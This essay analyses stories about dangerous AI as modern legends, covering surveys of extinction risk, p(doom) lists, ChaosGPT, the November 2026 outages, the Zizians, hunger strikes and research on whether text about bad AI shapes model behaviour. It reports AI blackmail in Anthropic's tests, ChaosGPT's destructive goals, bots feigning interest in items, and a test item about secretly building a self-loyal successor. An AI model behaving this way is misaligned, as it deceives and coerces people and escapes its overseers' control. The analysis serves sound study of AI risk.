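| AI does tedious work | Donor, helper or hero | AI should run Estonia because it has no emotions or prejudices |
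| AI is diabolical | Villain | A self-aware AI is steering the war in Ukraine towards nuclear destruction |
| Humans have qualities AI lacks | False hero | People call washing machines intelligent, but real AI is impossible |
| AI has qualities humans lack | Princess or her father | ChatGPT is polite, unlike people online |
| AI is wonderful | Helper or donor | Robots will one day have rights, and CAPTCHAs will disappear |
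| AI is funny | False hero | ChatGPT apologises like a former prime minister who used to bring cakes |

The match with Propp is loose, as Tins admits. Propp's roles depend on a plot with many steps, and a comment of two or three sentences often has room for only one character and one act. Most of the roles only show whether the commenter thinks AI is good or bad.

Commenters can leave out so much because readers already know the rest. One needed only the word "terminator" to turn a friendly discussion of ChatGPT's manners into a warning that people were helping to build, for free, the cyborg that would take their jobs. Another compared AI to the Kratt, a tireless artificial being in Estonian folklore that steals treasure for its master, and added that people always forget the part where a Kratt with no stealing to do kills the farmer who owns it. Estonians had this story about a dangerous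 artificial servant long before the paperclip thought experiment about AI.

Most tellers took a side, and only a few weighed both. The threads were more balanced because admirers and doubters answered one another. The debate that makes a story a legend took place more between comments than within them, so copying a single comment elsewhere leaves out most of the debate.

Tins found more fear in May and more jokes in September, and suggests that people had become used to ChatGPT. That is plausible, but his evidence for a change is weak. He counted threads instead of stories and gave no totals for the six types. He chose the sites himself, stopped collecting when the topics began to repeat, and could not always tell whether a person or a bot had written a comment. He still calls the material representative. It shows that all six types of story were circulating, but not how common each was.

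### Podcasts and the premises nobody states

A guest on a long podcast has time to give reasons. Lex Fridman, an AI researcher, interviews scientists and executives for two or three hours at a time, and Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what his guests said about AI's risks between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to do it, in four steps:

1. Two models summarised what each guest said about AI's effects on people, and a third combined the summaries.
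2. The models listed each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them.
3. They sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements, and marked each as stated or unstated.
4. They compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic to find where the two parted.

Of the resulting 1,943 conclusions, 76 per cent rested on at least one unstated premise. Guests nearly always stated their forecasts (95 per cent) and facts (91 per cent), but left unstated about a third of their causal claims and roughly 40 per cent of their definitions and value judgements. This probably matters for clips, because a forecast is easy to cut out and share, while the reasoning that supports it may already be incomplete in the full interview.

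Of the conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. One pair sets Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI cannot be controlled, against Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the danger exaggerated. Yampolskiy's argument has eight premises:

1. A perpetual motion machine is impossible.
2. Controlling a superintelligence permanently would require a comparable "perpetual safety machine".
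3. AI systems will keep improving, change their own code, and interact with malicious people.
4. An existential disaster leaves no second chance.
5. Guaranteeing permanent safety means writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.
6. *Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.* (unstated)
7. Mathematical checking of software can approach certainty but never reach it.
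8. A system that changes its own code can store parts of itself elsewhere, so no guarantee about it will last.

Yampolskiy concludes that the problem of control is effectively unsolvable in the long run. Most listeners will supply the sixth premise without noticing, and few would dispute it. There is a much larger gap between his conclusion that nobody can guarantee safety and the claim that disaster will happen. He does think disaster is nearly certain, but these eight premises don't establish it. A listener who retells them as a prediction of doom has to add that some bug will sooner or later be fatal.

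LeCun's argument has fifteen premises, and the models marked all of them as stated. He expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go, as they did with jet engines over decades. He also argues that if some systems go wrong, people can use good ones against them, and that throughout history countermeasures have followed each breakthrough. This rules out extinction only if the first serious failure leaves people able to respond. Yampolskiy raises that condition in his fourth premise, but someone who hears only LeCun's episode has to notice it for themselves.

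The two men disagree at the root about whether AI will improve gradually, whether good systems can contain bad ones, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second try. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. Their disagreement was typical of the debate on existential risk, where about two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causal claims and forecasts and only 11 per cent were about value judgements.

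Unstated premises can matter more than Yampolskiy's does. The investor Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He didn't state his premise that "AI might destroy humanity" is an extraordinary claim, which his opponents deny. Listeners who agree with him because the maxim is familiar also accept the disputed premise.

Podcast guests may have said some of the "unstated" premises aloud. The models extracted arguments from summaries, so they could have marked a premise as missing when the summary had left it out. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but the students also worked from the summaries.

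Nobody has measured what Fridman's listeners repeat afterwards, since Koçak and colleagues measured only what guests said. In the triclosan experiment, typically only three pieces of information remained after ten conversations, so most of Yampolskiy's eight premises would probably disappear quickly. But many podcast listeners already know something about the topic, unlike the participants in that experiment.

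The closest evidence about an audience comes from a public event at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, the typical attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50 per cent. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the audience had chosen to come, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced a good deal in between. People who seek out such events may already be far more worried than researchers, but the comparison doesn't show which arguments they remember.

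### How a median became "half of AI researchers"

The figure for researchers comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. An earlier survey in the series produced what may be the most repeated statistic about AI risk, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction.

AI Impacts sent its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to about 4,271 people who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17 per cent. One question asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 per cent. Nearly half of those who answered gave it at least 10 per cent, and a quarter gave it zero.

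Grace thought "extremely bad" ambiguous, so some respondents also received one of two more specific questions. One asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other asked for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, later reported how many people had answered each question and compared the results with those of a much larger survey in 2023:

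| Question | 2022: answers | 2022: median | 2023: answers | 2023: median | 2023: gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | not asked | | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The famous statistic comes from the question about loss of control. A median answer of 10 per cent means that at least half of the answers were 10 per cent or higher. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because losing control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. The loss-of-control question probably had the higher median because different people answered the two questions, or because a more specific story seemed more plausible.

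In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had appeared in a popular documentary about social media, used the statistic in a talk. It comes in the opening seconds of the video, the Center for Humane Technology's *The Ai Dilemma*. In their version, half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10 per cent chance that humans will go extinct because we can't control AI.

Harris and Raskin kept the cause, loss of control, which shows which survey question they were using. They dropped "disempowerment", the number of answers (162), and the lower median on the broader question. They also changed "those who replied" to "AI researchers". An extinction statistic makes a strong opening, but this one had little to do with the rest of the talk. They told the audience that they took the danger of AI outgrowing human control seriously but had not come to discuss it, and they spent most of their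 time on surveillance, scams and other harms of current AI.

They then compared humanity to passengers about to board a plane when half of the engineers who built it think there is a 10 per cent chance that it will crash. Raskin repeated the comparison in a television interview with Lester Holt, who replied, "Leave me at the gate!" The comparison adds a character and a decision to the statistic. But aircraft engineers have crash records and know the plane, whereas the researchers were guessing about machines that did not yet exist. "The engineers who built it" also suggests that the respondents worked at the leading AI companies, but AI Impacts had written to people who published conference papers.

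A claim can stay accurate in a shorter format. *Video Link*, a forum post with extracts from the television interview, quotes a description of the survey in which "nearly half" of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. That matches the result for the more general question almost exactly, and more than three times as many people answered that question as the narrower one.

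Some of the shortening began with the researchers themselves. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace summed up the two extinction questions as "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%". AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* notes that nearly half of the respondents gave an answer of 10 per cent or more, but warns that the question was not specifically about extinction. By May 2023 AI Impacts had listed ten notable works that cited the survey, five of them in the New York Times, including one by Harari and others.

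### Was the short version wrong?

Critics seized on the number of answers, but 162 people chosen at random can represent a larger group fairly well. For a share near one half, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percentage points either way. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the survey assigned its questions at random to keep it short, so nobody had avoided the subject. When 661 people answered the same question in 2023, 51 per cent gave 10 per cent or more. The number in the short version was therefore about right for that question, and the omission of "disempowerment" is a more serious fault than the small sample.

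The margin of error does not account for bias caused by people not replying. In 2023 about 15 per cent of those contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to respond. Grace's best evidence against this is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5 per cent. This makes a large bias unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

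A different objection is that the numbers mean very little. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invited speculation about extinction without describing how it would happen. Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider the risk a concern. She is right that a survey can settle that, but several hundred guesses are not a measurement of the risk, and the plane comparison encourages people to treat them as one.

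Other expert groups have given lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median of 3 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38 per cent. In another survey that year, 36 per cent of language-technology researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. People can therefore find real survey figures that are frightening or reassuring, whichever they want.

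Two retellings of the 2023 results introduced errors that made researchers sound less worried than they were. IFLScience called 5 per cent the "mean" prediction, but it was the median. The mean for the main extinction question was 16.2 per cent, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Gizmodo wrote in a caption that "some researchers" put the chance of extinction through loss of control at 10 per cent or more, when slightly more than half had done so.

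### p(doom): an opinion as a single number

"P(doom)", the term in Grace's summary, means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. It began as a joke among people who worry about AI and is now a standard interview question. Wikipedia and PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, both keep lists of famous people's answers.

A single figure for the probability of doom leaves out the reasoning that the podcast analysis tried to recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent and LeCun at below 0.01 per cent. Readers can see that the two men disagree enormously, but not that their disagreement depends on whether progress will be gradual, whether AI can be contained and whether people will get second chances. The numbers also change between tellings. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*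 (2025) gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99 per cent, a small change that raises the implied chance of survival tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

The predicted outcome can also change as a claim is repeated. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said on a podcast that there was a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". This included both faults in the AI itself and harm done by people, organisations or states. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives only "Dario Amodei: 10-25%", in a list that follows a sentence about extinction risk. But a civilisation-wide catastrophe need not kill everyone, and it could come from a war fought with AI rather than from a loss of control. A warning that definitions of "doom" vary appears only after the list.

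Scholars now use these lists as data. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes its illustrative estimates from PauseAI's page. It breaks the overall probability into four components and finds no expert estimates of any of them, so the public totals lack the component estimates that might justify them. For comparison, it gives a lower figure from the forecasting site Metaculus, where users in March 2026 put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with AI responsible for about 3 points of that. Lists of famous people's answers probably give higher figures because people with no strong view seldom announce a number.

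A short answer can keep the important details. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent, which specifies both the outcome and the period. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people treated his post as either a public-relations blunder or a marketing stunt before the company's stock-market listing. They were arguing about why he had said it, which a more precise statement could not have prevented.

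### Clips and the loss of "fiction"

Short videos leave less room for reasons than forums or podcasts do. *AI and post-SF world narratives (in reels)* (Mucko and Skokic, 2026) examines Instagram and YouTube clips in which founders, developers and chief executives of AI companies talk about the technology. The optimists present AI as the next stage of natural evolution, while the pessimists describe it as a force of nature that could break up society or wipe out humanity. Both kinds of metaphor leave out the people who decide to build AI, so viewers are left to choose between two futures that seem to happen by themselves.

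Many of the speakers, hopeful or not, use the line "it's not science fiction anymore". It takes only a few seconds to say and encourages an audience to take the story seriously, whereas qualifiers such as "hypothetical" or "in a test" encourage caution. Tellers of older legends did something similar when they insisted that the story had happened to a friend of a friend. The study is a conference paper, and its abstract does not say how many videos the two researchers examined, so it is better evidence that the line exists than that it is common.

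Longer videos can keep more of a story, as the 80,000 Hours film about *AI 2027* did by including both endings. But people often meet a long video through its title and description. In November 2025 Harris appeared on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, in an episode whose title included "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes". The description, which The Singju Post (2025) printed above its transcript, lists AI systems that can already "blackmail humans" but omits that the best-known cases came from tests with fictional victims. It also says that a small group of chief executives privately accept serious extinction risks while publicly selling only abundance. That adds a secret to the story, although Amodei had given his estimate on a podcast and it was listed on Wikipedia.

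## When people act out the stories

People who hear a story about dangerous AI usually repeat it, ignore it or argue with it. Occasionally someone goes further and sets up a real AI agent to play the villain, or goes on hunger strike outside a company's office. Folklorists call acting out a legend ostension. Using the example of a haunted house, Dégh and Vázsonyi distinguish this from faking a haunting, which they call pseudo-ostension, and from mistaking an ordinary noise for a ghost, which they call quasi-ostension. These terms fit some AI cases well and others badly.

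### ChaosGPT: a villain made to order

In April 2023 an anonymous user set up Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model plan its own steps towards a goal, with goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. According to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*, the user also switched on "continuous mode", despite an on-screen warning that the program might run forever or do things its user would not normally authorise. The user named it ChaosGPT and posted a video of it running.

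ChaosGPT began by planning to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about them and work them into its long-term plans. Futurism reported that it also tried to recruit a second AI agent, which replied that it stood for peace. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, published the day after the video, reported that its only real-world effect was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. In one of them, ChaosGPT called human beings destructive and selfish and promised to eliminate them.

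ChaosGPT's user never hid having chosen its goals, so although the project resembles pseudo-ostension, it lacks the deception a hoax requires. ChaosGPT was closer to an actor in a haunted-house attraction, whom the visitors have come to see. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* called it a macabre or entertaining experiment, depending on the viewer. A commenter in *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, wondered whether it was running, since the program would stop whenever its owner turned off the laptop. But anyone could run the same software, so there was little need to fake it.

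ChaosGPT also acted out a different story from the one that worries most safety researchers, in which a system ends up with aims that nobody meant to give it. ChaosGPT had the aims its user typed in, so if it had succeeded, the disaster would have been due to misuse.

Some reports made the user less prominent. IFLScience, plainly joking, opened by regretting to inform readers that an AI program was currently attempting to destroy humanity. A reader who repeats that sentence without the joking tone is telling a legend. Republic World, relying on the New York Post, credited Auto-GPT to OpenAI, although an independent developer had written it. The mistake makes a hobbyist's experiment look like the work of the best-known AI company.

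### The Facebook chatbots that invented a language

In 2017, Facebook researchers trained chatbots to bargain with each other over a set of objects, with no intention of acting out a story. The bots earned points for good deals but not for good English, and they drifted into a repetitive shorthand. Fortune (2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant the bot would take three things and leave the rest. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they adjusted the set-up and continued.

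The story changed at the end of July, when news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down a program that researchers had in fact altered, as Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017) recounts. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected headlines claiming that engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. One outlet described "a Skynet scenario". Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* linked the supposed shutdown to a public quarrel about AI a few days earlier between Elon Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. The quarrel had nothing to do with the experiment, but it gave the story one character who warned about AI and another who doubted the warnings.

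Corrections came quickly. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, criticised the coverage in a Facebook post on 31 July, and The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) mocked that coverage the next day. Facebook issued no statement. The story was still familiar enough in February 2026 for Fortune to retell and correct it when people became alarmed about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

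This is the clearest example of quasi-ostension among the AI stories. Outsiders saw a strange event and interpreted it as a legend they already knew, while the people who had run the experiment could explain what had really happened. Netimperative quotes the researchers' finding that the bots learned to feign interest in an item so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. Nobody had taught them to do this. The behaviour deserved attention because it is much closer to what safety researchers worry about than garbled English is, yet none of the headlines in The Logical Indian's list mentions it.

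### The outages of November 2026

The Facebook story began with one laboratory experiment, whereas millions of people experienced the outages of November 2026. Microsoft's e-mail service failed on the 11th. On the 13th, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency had failures within the next few days. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) describes how people online immediately blamed AI agents and expected something worse.

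Their suspicion had some basis. In October hackers had used AI in a wave of real attacks, which *The internet breaks* (Smith, 2026) likened to a tale of wizards who bring doom on their own realm. The FAA had also extended an AI system called SMART to the whole country on 10 November, three days before the flights stopped. But *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) explains that SMART only recommends routes to human specialists. Both officials and its maker denied that it was involved, and the FAA blamed a flood of network traffic that had destabilised old equipment.

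The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists the separate causes. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had been installing since the summer, and said its outage did not stem from AI. Chase had a software bug, and Apple had problems with an internal update.

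Such denials were hard to believe for anyone following the rest of the news. An attacker had broken into an unclassified CIA system. *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages* (Matthews, 2026) describes another confirmed attack, on a company whose software runs on many large websites. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, said on the Friday that nothing pointed to SMART, then suggested on the Monday that AI systems that can write and change code might be contributing to the outages.

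AI was one of several possible culprits. The activist Laura Loomer announced a coordinated cyberattack, without evidence. Other people warned that the internet and the banks would shut down on 17 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* that this rumour apparently grew out of a routine test of the national emergency alert system, scheduled for that day. One Facebook video, with more than 57,000 likes, suggested an electromagnetic pulse, a power grid failure or "an AI takeover". In such stories, the date and the threat stay fixed while the culprit varies, much as the vanishing hitchhiker can disappear from a car or a horse and cart.

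*Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) attributes some of the spread to automated accounts, using data from the monitoring firm PeakMetrics. Suspected bots wrote about 30 per cent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories, but bots write many ordinary posts too. During an outage at the software company Workday, suspected bots wrote 34 per cent of the conspiracy posts and 27 per cent of the others, a fairly small difference. The lack of an explanation may have mattered more, since speculative posts about Microsoft nearly tripled on the second day of its outage.

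Somebody also invented a statement by Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, which fed speculation that North Korean and Russian hackers had caused the banking failures. This fits pseudo-ostension better than ChaosGPT does, because the fake made a rumour look confirmed. However, the legend it supported was about foreign hackers, not AI.

The label "quasi-ostension" fits the claim that the outages were AI agents beginning to attack the world's computers, but not the weaker claim that AI had something to do with them. No evidence supports the first claim, and the known causes are ordinary. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to urgent repairs of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped to find those flaws, so it probably did contribute to at least one outage by prompting the rushed repairs.

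The cluster of outages was also less unusual than it felt. Walker reports that the tracking site Downdetector received nearly six million American complaints in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But there were only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Whittaker (2026) adds in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that people always ask him whether a big outage was a cyberattack, and that in more than a decade of reporting the answer has almost always been no.

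Tangermann (2026), in *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing*, cites reports of panic-buying at Costco warehouse stores. Like the parents who had Halloween sweets x-rayed, the shoppers took precautions against a threat without acting it out. We can infer little from this about what they believed, since banks and airlines really had been failing and a person can stock up on food without expecting an AI takeover.

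### The Zizians and the basilisk

The most serious case is the Zizians, a small group around the blogger Ziz LaSota, who was once on the fringes of the LessWrong community. In *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, Fenton (2026) calls the group cultlike and links it to six deaths. Two of the dead came from the group's own circle, so describing the case as six murders by the group would be misleading.

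One of them, Emma Borhanian, died in California in November 2022 when her landlord, Curtis Lind, shot her during what prosecutors describe as an attack on him by his tenants. Weeks later, the parents of another associate were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. Lind was stabbed to death in January 2025. Three days later, a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and another associate of the group, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shooting in Vermont.

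The criminal charges cover much less than the phrase "linked to six deaths" suggests. No court has convicted LaSota or Youngblut of killing anyone. LaSota faces a federal gun case in Maryland. Teresa Youngblut, a 22-year-old from Seattle, could receive the death penalty if a jury convicts her over Maland's killing. Her case was still in pre-trial hearings in late September (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026). Her lawyers dispute the official version of the shooting (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026) and complain that after 18 months they had received only limited evidence (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). Prosecutors in California charged another man with murdering Lind.

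LaSota has a real link to Roko's basilisk, the imagined AI that punishes people who knew about it and did not help. On her blog she described a period when she feared that hostile AIs would join forces to torture her if she kept trying to save the world. This reverses Roko's story, in which the AI punishes people for doing too little. Reporters have also connected the group's readiness for confrontation with its reading of timeless decision theory, which was that a person should never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences. If they are right, the idea that influenced the group most is closer to the standard answer to the basilisk, which is to ignore its threats, than to the basilisk itself.

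The deaths don't follow the basilisk's plot. The four victims from outside the group were a landlord, a married couple and a border agent, and killing them could neither help nor hinder a future AI. LaSota also held strong views on animal rights and an unusual theory of the two halves of the brain, and the tenants were in a dispute with Lind over rent. Anyone who blames the basilisk has to explain why it mattered more than these other beliefs and the rent dispute. The Logan murders are a useful warning, because many residents blamed them on a satanic cult that didn't exist. The Zizians are real, but reporters may still have been too quick to attribute several different crimes to one strange belief.

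Two later cases are more directly connected to fears about AI. In November 2025 OpenAI told its staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a protest group that had already disowned him. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old from Texas and alleged that he was carrying a document about AI and human extinction. If the prosecutors are right, he acted on a belief about AI catastrophe. Nobody has shown that such a belief led to the Zizian deaths.

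### The hunger strikes, and a test for ostension

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, asking the company to stop racing to build more powerful AI. His strike lasted about a month. Michaël Trazzi began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive to say publicly that the company would stop releasing its most advanced models if the other leading companies did the same. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week for health reasons.

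The strike can reasonably be called ostension. The strikers believed a story about AI destroying humanity, and they responded by refusing food as well as by arguing. A man on hunger strike on a pavement shows passers-by that he thinks there is an emergency, which fits the original, semiotic sense of ostension. Dégh and Vázsonyi wanted folklorists to study what legends lead people to do, and the strike would not have happened without this legend.

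The case against calling the hunger strikes ostension is stronger. Nobody in the usual stories of AI catastrophe goes on hunger strike, so the strikers weren't acting out any part of the plot. They took the method from a long tradition of political protest that includes the suffragettes and Gandhi. Reichstadter had climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest about abortion rights. The strikers also gave reasons and made demands, which a company could answer. If acting on any frightening claim were ostension, marching against nuclear weapons and building flood barriers would count too.

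This disagreement suggests a test. A deliberate act is ostension if it reproduces a role or event from a story that was already circulating and the story explains the form of the act. To check the second condition, one can ask whether someone who accepted the general claim but had never heard the story would have had a reason to do the same thing. The evidence should come from what the person said or from details that only the story supplies.

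Edgar Welch, who took guns to the Pizzagate restaurant, passes the test. Someone who only believed that powerful people abuse children would have had no reason to look for a basement in that particular building. The creator of ChaosGPT also passes, since world domination and immortality are a film villain's ambitions. The hunger strikers fail, because anyone who thinks a company is endangering lives might protest that way.

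The attack on Altman's home is harder to classify. It clearly resembles the scene in *Terminator 2* (1991) in which Sarah Connor attacks the home of the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, but someone who had never seen the film could also decide to attack the head of an AI company. Unless evidence appears that the attacker had such a scene in mind, this was violence based on a belief rather than the performance of a story.

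The test can also give different results for parts of the same event. If a protester outside an AI company dresses as a Terminator, the costume is ostension but the protest is not. The test can't show whether a belief is true or an act is justified. It does keep the folklorist's label from being used to dismiss people who have given their reasons, which is the danger in calling a protest "legend behaviour".

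### Why the dramatic cases cannot be counted up

These cases prove that some people act on stories about AI, but not how often belief leads to action. For violence, that would take two numbers:

share of believers who turn violent = believers who turn violent ÷ all believers

News coverage gives a rough idea of how many people have committed violence because they feared an AI catastrophe, but not of how many people strongly hold that fear. Suppose five people had committed such violence. The news stories would be the same whether 10,000 people strongly held the fear or ten million did, but the rate of violence would be one in 2,000 in the first case and one in two million in the second.

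Even the top number is uncertain. Reporters notice a petrol bomb but not the many people who hear the same argument and do nothing violent. They also have to guess at motives, and once a group is known for its views on AI, those views become the first explanation for anything its members do. Counting the Zizian deaths as AI violence would more than double the five in the example.

A fair count would need a systematic search, like Joel Best's for poisoned Halloween sweets, and a comparison with people of similar age and circumstances who don't hold the belief, because some of them commit violence too. Nobody has done this for fears about AI. Until someone does, the cases are poor evidence for or against the idea that such fears make people dangerous.

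## When language models learn from stories about AI

Developers train language models on enormous collections of web text, which include stories about AI in film reviews, arguments copied from LessWrong and news reports about Claude blackmailing an engineer. Some researchers suspect that a model trained on enough text about dangerous AI will behave more like the AI described in that text. The safety researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in March 2025. The idea has the ironic plot of a legend, but researchers can test it more directly than most legends by training models on different text and comparing how they behave.

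### How a story could reach behaviour

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. To predict how a story about a ship's computer continues, it has to learn what such computers usually do in stories. It can also absorb general statements, such as "AI systems resist being switched off", and apply them later in a quite different setting.

Pretraining therefore teaches the model patterns of behaviour for many kinds of character, including "an AI". When a prompt begins by telling the model that it is an AI assistant, the model continues the text as that character would. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour that the model then draws on.

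Developers then turn the model into a helpful assistant through post-training, which uses example conversations and feedback on its answers. The model mostly does what it was taught in situations this training covers, but the older expectations may resurface in others. A model whose post-training covered only polite conversation might fall back on them when it has unsupervised access to a company's e-mail and finds a message about a plan to replace it.

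Each step is plausible, but any of them could fail. The web also contains plenty of text about harmless AI, good post-training may leave few gaps, and a model could learn blackmail from thrillers about people.

### Models trained on different text

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis, using models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is tiny by current standards. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text filtered to remove nearly everything about AI, a little over 9 per cent of the pretraining text. They trained two more on the ordinary text with about 1 per cent machine-written documents added. One model's added documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems behaving well. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, science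 fiction and film summaries.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. A language model wrote the questions from well-known texts on AI safety. One question comes from *AI 2027*, in which a system called Agent-4 works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. The model being tested chooses between building a successor that follows its developers' goals and building one that secretly keeps the model's own goals.

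About two-thirds of the questions came from articles and podcasts, and the added documents covered the same situations. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect spreads to new situations. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. In the right-hand columns, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Text about AI in training | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
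|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Nearly all removed | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

The first column seems to support the hypothesis. The model chose badly less often when trained on less text about AI, and more often when trained on more bad examples. But the rise from 45 to 51 per cent did not carry over to the textbook questions. After post-training, the model with bad examples throughout did better on both sets of questions than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained early on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress.

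Timing seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers added about a tenth as many bad examples, but only at the end of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action in 74 per cent of article questions and 68 per cent of textbook ones. Post-training reduced these figures but left them above the ordinary model's. Frightening text can do lasting harm under some conditions, but stories on the web are usually scattered throughout the training text, which looks more like the milder case.

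The difference between the first two rows is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers presented every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 per cent. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to choose by position, which may have raised its score towards 50. The filter also removed neutral and friendly text about AI, so the drop to 31 per cent cannot be attributed to the removal of catastrophe stories alone.

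The result for good examples is much clearer because it held for both sets of questions and persisted after post-training. But choosing an answer in a quiz is very different from sending a threatening e-mail. The researchers could afford only one training run for each mixture, and their post-training was simpler than that of the leading companies.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Anthropic had a real failure to explain, because Claude Opus 4 had usually blackmailed the fictional executive in its tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, published on 8 May, considered three hypotheses:

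1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Training for other abilities had produced it as a side effect.
3. The safety training had a gap, and in that gap Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the third explanation is largely responsible. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, but the blackmail test let the model act alone with software tools. Further post-training also made the behaviour somewhat rarer, which it should not have done if post-training were the cause.

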